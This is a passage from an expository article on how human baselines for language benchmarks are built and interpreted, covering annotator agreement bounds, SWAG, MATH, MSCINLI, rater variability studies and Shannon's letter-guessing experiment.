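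Kwiatkowski and colleagues combined annotators' votes into a "super-annotator". For each question with 25 annotations, they set five aside as references and used the other 20 as votes. If fewer than 8 of the 20 annotators found an answer, the super-annotator's response was "no answer". Otherwise, it was the most popular answer. The super-annotator reached an F1 of 87.2 on long answers and 75.7 on short ones, compared with 73.4 and 57.5 for a "single annotator".

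That label is misleading next to the baselines discussed so far. Annotations came from a pool of around 50 people, and the paper treats a single annotator's response as a random draw from that pool, with a new draw for each question. So the 73.4 is closer to the average competence of the pool, not the score of one person who answered every question.

An annotator loses points for a reasonable answer that too few others gave, so a score of 73.4 doesn't mean that people got a quarter of the questions wrong. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample of 139 long answers and judged 90% of them acceptable, including 31% that were correct but debatable. Under the scoring rule, single annotators had a precision of only 80.4%.

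### How a model can beat the people who trained it

The training set of Natural Questions has about 307,000 questions with one annotation each. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a model trained on these single annotations can do better than a single annotator.

Imagine a question where 60% of annotators would mark a certain paragraph and 40% would say that the page has no answer. The chance that at least two of five reference annotators mark the paragraph is

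$$1 - 0.4^5 - 5(0.6)(0.4^4) \approx 0.91.$$

A test-taker who always marks the paragraph on such questions is right 91% of the time. A human annotator, who can't know that their doubts are a minority view, marks it 60% of the time and says "no answer" the other 40%, so their chance of being right is $0.6 \times 0.91 + 0.4 \times 0.09$, or 58%.

A model can learn this from single annotations. It never gets 100 opinions on one question, but it trains on thousands of similar questions, and annotators found an answer to about 60% of them. If it learns these proportions well, it can give the response most likely to be right, whereas each human annotator gives a personal opinion. If everyone who answers picks the same paragraph, marking that paragraph is more likely to be right than giving no answer whenever more than about 31% of annotators would mark it. An ideal test-taker would therefore often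 answer when most people would not.

The prediction soon came true. In *RikiNet*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first single model to beat the single annotator on both kinds of answer. The model scores each possible answer and responds only if the score passes a threshold. The benchmark's official evaluation script helps set this threshold, so the model can learn how readily to answer.

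| Test-taker | Long-answer F1 | Short-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| RikiNet, one model | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| RikiNet, several models combined | 76.1 | 61.3 |
| Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The single model's lead is too small to establish much. Its scores come from the test set of 7,842 questions, while the human scores come from the small set with 25 annotations. The single annotator's long-answer recall is based on at most 302 questions, so its margin of error alone is at least 5 points. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) gives 79.8 as the best long-answer score on the test set, from a later combination of models described in *Poolingformer* (2021). That score is a more convincing lead over the single annotator, but it is still more than 7 points below the super-annotator.

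Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the super-annotator's score as an "effective upper bound" for a trained model. It is a sensible target, but a model could in principle exceed it. Twenty votes give only an estimate of how the whole pool of annotators would answer, and a model trained on the pool's answers to 307,000 questions might estimate that better.

A model that wins in this way may just be better than the annotator at predicting which answers other people would accept, and not necessarily better at understanding the page. That skill is useful for a search engine, but calling it "superhuman reading comprehension" would be misleading.

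### What agreement implies about accuracy

Most language benchmarks take their reference labels from people, so the label ceiling depends on how often those people were right. If five independent annotators with 80% accuracy vote on each yes-or-no label, about 94% of the labels are correct, so a flawless test-taker scores about 94%. If one such annotator labels each item, the flawless test-taker scores about 80%.

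Nobody knows the annotators' true accuracy, but the first section gave a limit on it that *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives from agreement. The proof takes only a few lines. As before, $\ell_i$ is annotator $i$'s answer and $\ell_\star$ is the true one. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so for any two different annotators

$$P(\ell_i = \ell_j) \ge P(\ell_i = \ell_\star \mid \ell_j = \ell_\star)\,P(\ell_j = \ell_\star) \ge P(\ell_i = \ell_\star)\,P(\ell_j = \ell_\star).$$

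The second inequality assumes that one annotator being right does not make the other less likely to be right. An annotator always agrees with themselves, so the inequality also holds when $i = j$. Averaging over all $K^2$ pairs turns the left side into the mean agreement and the right side into the square of the average accuracy. Taking square roots shows that average accuracy is at most the square root of mean agreement.

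Because the limit for a single annotator is always 100%, this method could never certify that a model is better than a lone annotator.

The assumption seems reasonable for most tasks, because questions that are hard for one person are usually hard for others. The paper checks it using 100 computer-generated images for which the correct answers are known. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in the images. On colours, workers were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. On shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

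Shared errors, which make voting less useful, also make this limit less informative. If every annotator misreads an instruction in the same way, they agree perfectly and the limit is 100%, however wrong they are. High agreement therefore can't prove that accuracy is high, although low agreement does prove that average accuracy is below a certain level.

The paper also uses a tighter version of the bound that leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves. For two annotators who agree on 80% of items, it caps average accuracy at 89% instead of 95%. But the proof doesn't cover this version, which can fail. Suppose one annotator is always right and the other is right 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of items, so the tighter version caps their average accuracy at 77%, even though their actual average is 80%. This version is also undefined for a single annotator, because it divides zero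 by zero.

The choice of version affects the paper's most striking result. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, five annotators labelled each of 10,000 test items. The tighter version puts the average annotator at 87.9% or below, and the proven version at 90.4% or below. A model called SemBERT matched 91.9% of the reference labels. Using the tighter version, the paper reports more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT beats the average annotator. Repeating the calculation with the proven version gives about 70%.

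The result also depends on the assumption that, when a reference label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. This held in the image experiments, but those models learned to detect objects from generated images, so they probably had little chance to learn the annotators' mistakes. A language model trained on thousands of labels from the same crowd could easily learn them. The paper recommends collecting a small set of labels known to be true and testing the assumptions on it, which seems essential here.

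### Does agreement between annotators cap a model's score?

A stronger claim about agreement has circulated for decades: if two people agree on 80% of items, no model can do better than 80%. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that make some version of it, several by prominent researchers, but none cites a source. Boguslav and Cohen searched for one and also hired a professional search service, but neither search found any.

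The earliest of the six, by Gale and colleagues, makes a more careful claim than the later slogan. They assumed that disagreement between judges limits our ability to *measure* a program's performance. If the judges can't settle which sense a word has, it's hard to show that one program is better than another. They found that the size of this real problem depends heavily on the task. Julia Jorgensen had earlier asked nine people to sort sentences on filing cards by the sense of a noun, and they agreed only 68% of the time. Gale and colleagues instead asked judges the simpler question of whether two uses have the same sense, and got 96.8% agreement.

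Jorgensen's 68% agreement figure should already have raised doubts about treating human agreement as a cap on a program's accuracy. Gale and colleagues estimated that a program which ignores context and always picks a word's most common sense would be right about 75% of the time on ambiguous words. Even this very crude program appeared to exceed the supposed ceiling, although the two figures don't strictly contradict each other because they come from different words and measure slightly different things.

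Boguslav and Cohen collected 20 systems, from six papers, that had scored above the agreement between annotators. Most of the papers dealt with clinical or other medical text, and one covered the detection of lies in courtroom testimony, a task at which people do barely better than chance. For tasks with two options, some of these counterexamples may come from the choice of measure. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but a system's F1 score does not. Two annotators who agree on 80% of evenly split yes-or-no items have a kappa of only 0.6. Boguslav and Cohen point out that kappa and F1 coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text.

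Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) removed this doubt in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by using the same measures for people and models. In their first simulation, each item is a number, and two simulated annotators answer "yes" with a probability that rises with that number. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learns from the combined labels. Both annotators then label the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators.

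The reason is the same as in Natural Questions. Consider an item to which 70% of annotators would answer "yes". Two of them agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with either one 70% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of annotators (at least half) prefers one of two answers, the model's advantage is

$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1),$$

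which is never negative and is largest, at 12.5 points, when $p$ is 75%. A comparison between two people contains the random variation of both, but a comparison between a consistent model and a person contains it only once.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", made their answers more consistent, left a second variable that the annotators used out of the model's input, and in half the cases made the model's answers random too. The model still scored higher in 46 of 54 combinations. Its answers were random in seven of the eight exceptions. Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

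The simulations provide many counterexamples to the claim that human agreement always caps a model's performance, and one would be enough to disprove it. But the 46 out of 54 isn't a success rate for real systems, because Richie and colleagues chose the hidden variable's range so that the model would sometimes exceed human agreement and sometimes fall short of it. A model that misses much of what people notice in a text will fall short, which the researchers suggest was normal for decades. This may be why the supposed cap looked convincing.

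There is still a limit, only a looser one. Suppose that the reference labels come from single annotators, chosen at random for each item. If the most popular answer to an item has a share $p$ of the annotators, no test-taker can expect to match the label more often than $p$. Two annotators agree on that item with probability at least $p^2$. Averaging over items, and using the fact that the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, gives

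$$\text{best possible score} \le \sqrt{\text{mean agreement between two annotators}}.$$

Agreement of 80% therefore limits a model to about 89%, not 80%. The formula resembles the earlier limit on annotators' accuracy because the argument is nearly the same, with the most popular answer in place of the true one. Models can score higher if the labels come from a vote, because the result of a vote is easier to predict than one annotator's answer.

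*TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how people rate foods. It compares rankings from two halves of its tasting panel and still calls their reliability of 0.825 "an approximate ceiling for model performance". Both halves contain noise from individual tasters, so a consistent model might exceed this figure. The median taster reaches 0.650 and the best model 0.661 on the same comparisons, so whether a model could exceed 0.825 makes no practical difference for now.

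Anyone who estimates a ceiling from annotators' answers should avoid testing models on those same answers, because the estimate would fit accidental quirks in them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring the model. Under this method, a score clearly above the estimated ceiling is taken as a sign that the ceiling was too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the model and the ceiling were measured under different conditions, rather than as evidence that the model is superhuman.

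Agreement is still worth reporting, because it predicts how well models will do even though it doesn't cap them. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, runs with higher agreement between annotators also tended to have higher model scores, with a correlation of 0.48. Angus Roberts and colleagues, whom *SemClinBr* quotes, had described agreement on clinical text as an indication of how hard the task is rather than an upper bound. But *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and real subjectivity as possible causes of low agreement. Better guidelines can fix the first two, which raises the supposed ceiling without any change in the model or the texts.

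Believing in the cap can lead researchers to collect new data unnecessarily. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had reached the agreement "ceiling" on older sets, but those sets might still have been useful for distinguishing better models from worse ones.

The two annotators in the first simulation follow the same rule, so they could be one person who labels the test items twice. A model trained on that person's labels would match the person's answers more often than the person would match their own earlier answers. An author who retakes their own test after a few months can learn how much their answers vary, but even if they knew their consistency exactly, they couldn't work out from it how high a model could score.

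## Experiments that compare one author or expert with other people

To find out whether an author's score resembles other people's, researchers have to give the author and other people the same questions. Linguists have done this on a fairly large scale with their own judgements about sentences, but language benchmarks rarely include such a comparison. The clearest example is SWAG, which tested one author. The other studies below compare students, crowd workers and hired specialists. None of these studies drew authors at random, so together they can't show how authors in general compare with other people.

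### SWAG's author and five crowd workers

*Swag* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions built from video captions. The test-taker reads one caption and the start of the next, then picks the most plausible of four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at the piano. In the correct ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she is in the crowd watching the dancers. In the test set, the correct ending always comes from the real caption, and a language model generated the other three.

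Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and the paper's first author, Rowan Zellers, answered 100 of these questions. One worker scored 82.8, and Zellers, listed as "Expert" in the results table, scored 85.0. A majority vote of three workers scored 85.1, and a vote of all five scored 88.0.

The 82.8 can't be one worker's score on 100 questions, because that would be a whole number. It matches 414 correct answers out of 500, so it is almost certainly the average of the five workers. Similarly, 85.1 matches 851 correct answers out of 1,000, which fits an average over the ten possible groups of three workers. The row for one worker is therefore an estimate of average competence from a small sample, much like the "single annotator" in Natural Questions. The only single-annotator baseline in the paper is the author's.

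The author scored 2.2 points higher than the average worker. This is a direct but rough estimate of $\beta$, the amount by which people in an author's position outscore the population, and it is surprisingly small. With the variances assumed earlier (25 between people and 850 for the remainder), the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. That margin applies only to this author, and an estimate for authors in general would need several of them. The five workers' individual scores would have given some idea of how much people differ on the task, but the paper reports only their average.

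A small $\beta$ is plausible here because the author hadn't written the questions. Knowing that a language model produced the wrong endings probably helped a little, but the author had no deliberate traps to remember.

### Is the upper bound above 88?

Zellers and colleagues inferred that the "effective upper bound on our dataset is likely even higher" than 88, because five workers voting together had beaten their in-house expert.

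The vote got three more questions right than the author. If both answered the same 100 questions, as seems likely, the strongest evidence for the vote would be that it got right everything the author did, plus three more. Even then, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.25. The comparison is also between a group and one person, so we can infer very little about the ceiling from the author's lower score.

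A better argument is that accuracy rises with the number of voters, from 82.8 with one to 85.1 with three and 88.0 with five, and might keep rising. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* warns that one, three or five raters per item are often too few.

But the votes helped much less than they would have if the workers had made their mistakes independently. By the voting formula from the previous section, three independent workers who are each right 82.8% of the time would score 92% by majority, and five would score 96%. These figures are slightly too low for SWAG, because with four options, two of five votes can win if the other three all differ. Five independent workers would get 12 or more of 100 questions wrong less than once in a thousand attempts. The actual workers must often have missed the same questions, either because those questions mislead people in the same way or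 because the labels are faulty.

The upper bound depends on which of these it was. Suppose that 12 of the 100 labels are wrong and no worker ever picks them, while each worker is right 94% of the time on the other 88 questions. The workers would then average about 83 and a vote of five would score about 88, as in the paper. The label ceiling would be 88, so adding voters would not help.

It could also be that every label is right, but 15 questions are so misleading that each worker has only a 30% chance of getting them right, compared with 92% for the rest. The average is again about 83, and a vote of five scores about 87, but a perfect reader would score 100. A larger vote would score lower, eventually falling to 85, because a big enough crowd would get every misleading question wrong. Both scenarios predict about 87 for a vote of three, a little more than the reported 85.1. The upper bound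 may well be above 88, but the human scores alone don't establish that.

There is some reason to doubt SWAG's labels. For all but the first thousand or so examples, only one worker checked each example. The worker saw the real caption among six possible endings, and the researchers accepted it if the worker ranked it best or second best. About a quarter of the accepted captions were ranked second. In those cases the researchers removed the ending ranked first, but another worker might have preferred one of the remaining endings to the real caption.

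However, in the paper, workers also compared the correct ending with the best model's choice on 100 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. They preferred the correct ending 94% of the time. This suggests that fewer than 12% of labels are plainly wrong, although the model's choice wasn't always the strongest alternative. Shared mistakes and ambiguous questions probably explain part of the shortfall.

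### BERT lands between the author and the vote

The best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%. *BERT* (2018) reports 86.3% for Google's language model of the same name, and its table also lists two human scores, the expert's and the vote of five. Both human scores come from 100 samples, according to a footnote, but the table doesn't identify the expert as SWAG's first author.

| Test-taker | Accuracy on SWAG (%) | Questions | 95% Wilson interval |
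|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five workers | 82.8 | 100 | |
| First author | 85.0 | 100 | 77–91 |
| Vote of three workers | 85.1 | 100 | |
| BERT | 86.3 | about 20,000 | 86–87 |
| Vote of five workers | 88.0 | 100 | 80–93 |

BERT scored higher than the author but not higher than the vote. Neither comparison was conclusive, because BERT's score lies well inside the intervals around both human scores. A New York Times headline nonetheless announced "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence".

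Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. They trained and tested it on versions of the dataset with some of the information removed. With only the four endings and no context, its accuracy on the validation set fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. With the context but with the words of each ending in random order, it fell by less than 10 points. With no context and scrambled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT could therefore answer most questions without the context or the word order of the endings. Zellers and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned to tell human writing from the output of SWAG's language model, and that the underlying task "remains unsolved".

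A better human baseline, such as a vote of fifty people on all 20,000 questions, would have shown whether BERT scored higher than they did, but not whether BERT got its score by understanding the captions.

The same paper introduced HellaSwag, a harder test based on video captions and how-to articles from WikiHow. Its machine-written endings are better, and the researchers selected them because they fooled BERT. BERT scored 47.3% and humans scored 95.6%. This time the human score is a vote of five workers on 200 questions from each source, weighted by each source's share of the benchmark. The results table has no row for an expert or a single worker.

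Those five workers answered questions that other workers had already screened. On the video captions, people at first scored 60%. Over several rounds, workers rated the endings, and the researchers replaced machine-written endings that seemed realistic and kept the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. The human score rose to 94%. This screening is sensible because it removes questions with two good answers, but it also removes questions that people find difficult. So although 95.6% is a fair score for people on HellaSwag, it is a poor guide to how well they predict what happens next in a video.

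Some flawed questions survived the screening. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. It flagged 8.0% as having several correct options and 1.1% as having the wrong best answer. A flawless reader who picked the labelled option half the time in the first group and never in the second would score about 95%. That is close to the score from the vote of five, so models may have almost no room to improve on the human score. Chizhov and colleagues also found that the old shortcut partly remained. When they removed the question text or replaced it with filler, about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same.

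*CODAH* (2019), a commonsense benchmark in a similar style, reports a mean accuracy of 95.3% for three annotators, who covered 707 questions between them. A vote might have scored higher, but BERT scored 69.5%, so the choice between a mean and a vote hardly affects the comparison. That choice mattered a great deal on SWAG, where all the human scores lay within about five points of each other and BERT's fell among them.

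### Six students and 20 competition problems

Most adults can do SWAG's task without preparation, which is one reason the author and the workers scored so similarly. Competition mathematics requires preparation. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students 20 random problems from their benchmark's test set. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand.

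| Participant | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Computer science PhD student who dislikes mathematics | 8 |
| Student ambivalent about mathematics | 13 |
| Student who likes mathematics | 14 |
| Student who likes mathematics | 15 |
| Student with a perfect score in a US contest and several appearances at the national olympiad | 18 |
| Three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

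The paper's introduction mentions only the first and last of these people, the two whose scores appeared in the first section. The average of all six is 72%.

The test had only 20 problems, but the difference between the PhD student and the medalist is too large to be luck. Their 95% Wilson intervals are about 22% to 61% and 70% to 97%, respectively. After allowing for sampling noise, the six students' true accuracies have a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, about three times the figure assumed for the invented benchmark. With that much variation, a baseline from one person would have a margin of error of more than 30 points either way, however many problems that person answered.

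The 16-point spread doesn't describe students in general, however. It depends on who Hendrycks and colleagues happened to include, and their group ranges from someone who dislikes mathematics to one of the most successful competitors of their generation. The average also depends on who was included. Replacing the medalist with a second reluctant student who scored 8 would lower it from 72% to 63%.

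When a skill takes years to learn, one person's score depends mostly on whom the researchers picked. On MATH, a model that solved 70% of the problems could have looked superhuman or mediocre depending on that choice alone.

A person could score higher than the medalist's 90%. An hour for 20 problems is three minutes each, and both of the medalist's mistakes were small arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an expert could in theory score 100% with enough time. The two best students tied at 18, but 20 problems at this level can't show whether they are equally good.

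The choice of human made little difference in 2021, because the models in the paper scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, far below even the lowest human score of about 40%. It mattered more as models improved from 40% to 90%, but they now score above that range. In July 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) described MATH as "largely solved".

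The most useful feature of the MATH baseline is its description of each participant, which lets readers choose their own comparison. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, similarly describes five teams. One consists of computer science students who had competed in olympiads at school, and another of five researchers with doctorates. A third team, with two olympiad gold medalists, attempted 44 problems and solved 25. Its members worked in parallel and competed with each other, so the result is a group score and can't be read as that of a typical medalist. It also can't be compared directly with a vote in which everyone answers every question.

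### Training, selection and corrected labels

Differences in skill don't always take years to develop. The three human estimates in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* rise from 81.0% for untrained annotators to 96.7% in the formal round. Training may explain part of the increase, but other things also changed between the estimates.

The benchmark, SC-G4, consists of 1,835 questions that GPT-4 wrote to make itself fail, such as how many words in a sentence end in "s". The annotators were undergraduates in English programmes. For the human score, they judged whether GPT-4's answers were correct instead of answering the questions themselves, and they could use search engines and other tools.

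GPT-4 got 45% of the questions right, so a person who marked every answer as wrong would score 55% on the full benchmark without reading anything. Comparing the human scores directly with the model scores means little, because the people were marking answers and the models were answering questions.

The paper describes the 81.0% as accuracy "by majority vote" on 20 items. One majority vote per item can't produce that figure, because it would require 16.2 correct items. The figure does match 81 correct answers among the five annotators' 100 individual judgements, so it is probably their average accuracy. With 20 items and the variances assumed earlier, its margin of error is about 10 points. The trained annotators' 90.2% came from a different set of 100 items, so easier items could explain much of the rise.

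Selection also affected the average. One of the five annotators failed the test that followed the training. Excluding that person raises the average from 90.2% to 92.5%, which implies that they scored 81%. Researchers who drop annotators after a test measure only people who pass it, and a single-annotator baseline from someone who qualified this way would leave out people like the one who failed.

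The 96.7% is even less like an ordinary test score, because the final labels came from the annotators' own first judgements, after checking and revision. If nobody noticed an annotator's mistake, it stayed in the final label and was counted as correct. In effect, the figure measures how often the checkers left an answer unchanged. That is useful for judging the annotation process, but it would overstate accuracy if the checkers missed errors. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* describes a manual review of a random 10% of the annotations as routine quality control.

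The researchers would have had to test the same people before and after training to measure its effect, using comparable items that someone else had labeled.

### Experts and outsiders on scientific text

Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, used a cleaner design. Their benchmark shows two sentences from computing research papers, and the test-taker decides whether the second restates the first, follows from it as a conclusion, contrasts with it, or is unrelated to it. Three people with a background in the relevant fields and three without one labelled the same small random sample of the test set. None of the six had helped build the benchmark.

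The experts averaged a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the four relations) of 89.3, and the non-experts averaged 79.8. Accuracy gives almost the same numbers. Both groups worked on the same items under the same instructions, so harder questions can't explain the difference, although they might in SC-G4. With only three people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap between experts and non-experts in general runs from about zero to 20 points. Knowledge of the field very probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

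Sadat and Caragea's choice of test items may favour the experts, because the researchers had already removed pairs that confused other experts. The second sentence in most pairs originally began with a phrase such as "therefore" or "in contrast", which the researchers removed and used to assign a provisional label. Three other experts then labelled the pairs without seeing the phrase. The researchers kept a pair only if a majority of the three agreed with the provisional label, which excluded 12% of the pairs. HellaSwag used the same kind of screening, but with crowd workers instead of specialists.

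The best model in the paper, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, scored 77.2, which is 12 points below the experts' mean but less than 3 below the non-experts' mean. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so any of the three would have given nearly the same baseline. The non-experts' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If their scores follow a bell curve with that mean and spread, a single non-expert would score below RoBERTa more than a quarter of the time, and with that person as the baseline, the paper would have reported that the model beats humans.

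## How much individuals differ on the same language task

The margin of error around one annotator's score depends mostly on how much people differ. The variance formula has so far used an assumed standard deviation of 5 points, but a few studies have given the same language task to enough people to measure the actual value.

### Seven students and the Treebank's noun phrases

Base noun phrase chunking means bracketing the simple noun phrases in a sentence, such as "the man" in "the man ran". The reference labels usually come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists analysed by hand, and they follow conventions that few readers would guess. For example, an annotator has to split "New York Friday" into two phrases and include "about" in "about $5".

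Ngai and Yarowsky, in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, gave this task to seven graduate students in computer science. Five were native speakers of English, and none had formal training in linguistics. They practised on up to 50 sentences, seeing the Treebank's answer after each, and stopped when they felt ready. This practice took about 15 minutes on average. Each then labelled 500 sentences to train a program, followed by 100 test sentences. The table compares their F1 scores on the test sentences with the scores of four published programs of the time (92.0, 92.4, 92.4 and 92.8).

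| Annotator | F1 | Programs with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 91.3 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 86.1 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 83.9 | 4 of 4 |

The first annotator scored a tenth of a point above the best of the four programs, and the last scored eight points below the weakest. A paper that used only one annotator could therefore have reported either that people were still ahead of every program or that every program beat people, depending on which of the two it used. Both were graduate students who had practised on Treebank sentences, so the paper could have described either one in the same way.

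The seven scores have a mean of 89.3 and a standard deviation of 3.4. A hundred newspaper sentences contain roughly 600 of these phrases, so chance variation in each score is only about one point, which leaves about 3 points for real differences between the students. If one student, picked at random, had provided the human baseline, its margin of error would have been about 7 points either way. With only seven students, the estimate of the spread is imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.2 to 7.5, so the 5 points assumed earlier would also fit these data.

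Some of the difference may come from how carefully people work. The students took between 8 and 30 minutes to label a batch of 50 sentences, and programs trained on the faster students' labels tended to do worse. Each program scored close to the student whose labels it was trained on, so the faster students were probably among the lowest scorers. An author who labels the test set for their own paper presumably takes as much time as the slowest students did.

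All seven students could presumably read the sentences without trouble, but they also had to learn the Treebank's conventions. The programs had a big advantage here because they learned from thousands of Treebank sentences, while the students had seen at most a hundred with the official answers.

### Eighty raters and 140 speeches

Unlike the Treebank, judgments of how fluent a speaker sounds have no answer key, so researchers usually compare a rater with the average of many others. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) does this with an unusually large archive. About 80 trained raters scored the same 140 recordings, nearly all of them by Asian learners of English role-playing a conversation about part-time jobs. The raters gave marks from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency.

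The reliability of a single rater's fluency marks was 0.37. Roughly speaking, 37% of the variation in one rater's marks reflected differences between speeches that raters in general would recognise, and the rest was personal taste or inconsistency. (A rater who is equally strict with everyone loses nothing on this measure.) If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

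$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.37$, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.54, the average of seven 0.80, and the average of eighty 0.98. The average of all 80 is therefore a very stable standard, but a single rater is a poor substitute for it.

Uehara also measured how well each rater's ranking of the speeches matched the consensus ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For fluency, the mean correlation was 0.62, but the median was 0.73, a quarter of the raters reached 0.80 or more, and the best reached 0.88. The means for the other nine criteria were slightly lower, down to 0.57.

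The mean (0.62) is so far below the median (0.73) because some raters agreed very little with the others. The top half of raters averaged at least 0.77, since all of them scored at least 0.73 and half of them scored at least 0.80. The bottom half must therefore have averaged at most about 0.48. With 140 speeches, chance moves a correlation of this size by only about 0.1 either way, so most of the gap between the two halves must be real.

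The mean and median therefore set different standards for a machine. A scoring system with a correlation of 0.70 would be above the raters' mean but below more than half of the individual raters. A language school that assigns each batch of recordings to a random rater gets the mean correlation in the long run, weak raters included, so it would gain by switching to the 0.70 system. Someone who wants to know whether the system is better than a typical rater should use the median.

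Uehara uses the mean as the main bar because it agrees with the reliability formula's prediction (0.60), but reports both. The paper's own system scored 0.82, above both bars and higher than 81% of the raters. That is a strong result, but "ceiling" in the title is misleading, since about one rater in five scored higher.

### Slovene hints, and how much of a spread is chance

*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) introduces a test of whether a reader can work out what a speaker of Slovene means but doesn't say. In one question, Ema has spent her holiday in a forest cabin. When a friend asks how it was, she says, "It was so green." The test-taker chooses among five options, including that the holiday didn't impress her and "none of the above".

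The 300 questions fall into five equal groups. In four of them, the speaker appears to break one of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: be truthful (Quality), say as much as is needed (Quantity), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). In the fifth, the speaker means exactly what they say. Seventy-nine volunteers recruited through social media each received a questionnaire of 50 random questions with no other instructions, and 57 of them completed it.

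Individual raters averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On Manner the standard deviation was 16 points, which looks like an enormous difference between people. But each rater answered only about ten Manner questions. If all 57 had exactly the same 68% chance of getting each one right, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{10}} \approx 0.15,$$

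or 15 points. The same calculation for the other groups gives the last column below.

| Kind of remark | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between raters | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Quantity | 84 | 12 | 12 |
| Relation | 86 | 14 | 11 |
| Manner | 68 | 16 | 15 |
| Literal | 93 | 9 | 8 |
| All 50 questions | 84 | 6 | 5 |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the spread in every group except Relation. Removing chance leaves a true standard deviation of about 3 points over the whole test, or between 2 and 4 allowing for rounding in the published figures. Slovene speakers who volunteer for such a test seem to perform fairly similarly on it.

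Brglez and Vintar also combined the raters' answers into six complete sets, which averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The mean hardly changed because each set uses one person's answer to each question, not a vote. The standard deviation is smaller because the tests are longer and each set mixes several raters, so it doesn't measure how much individuals differ, even though it happens to be close to the estimate above.

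OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene prompts, three points below the average rater. If the raters' scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten raters scored lower than GPT-5 on their 50 questions. Using any one of them as the baseline would have put GPT-5 ahead of humans, in most cases because that rater had an unlucky draw of questions. A longer test would have helped, whereas the chunking students already had enough phrases to show how they differed.

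### Shannon's one guesser

The best-known human score in the study of language probably came from one person. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English, the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient possible code would need. Predictable text has low entropy because a code can leave out what the reader could guess. With 26 letters and a space, the entropy would be 4.75 bits if every symbol were equally likely and independent of the others.

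Shannon used a person's knowledge of English as the measuring instrument. The subject saw part of a text and kept guessing the next letter until the guess was right, and Shannon counted the guesses. The main texts were 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100 and the second in 7 more.

Let $q_i$ be the share of letters that take exactly $i$ guesses. Shannon proved that the entropy lies between

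$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \quad\text{and}\quad -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_{28}$ is zero. The upper limit works because the list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. Anyone with an exact copy of the guesser (Shannon imagined an identical twin) could turn the counts back into letters. For 100 letters of context the limits came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

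Shannon does not name "the subject", but he thanks Mary Shannon and B. M. Oliver for help with the experiments. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), the only subject was Shannon's wife, Mary.

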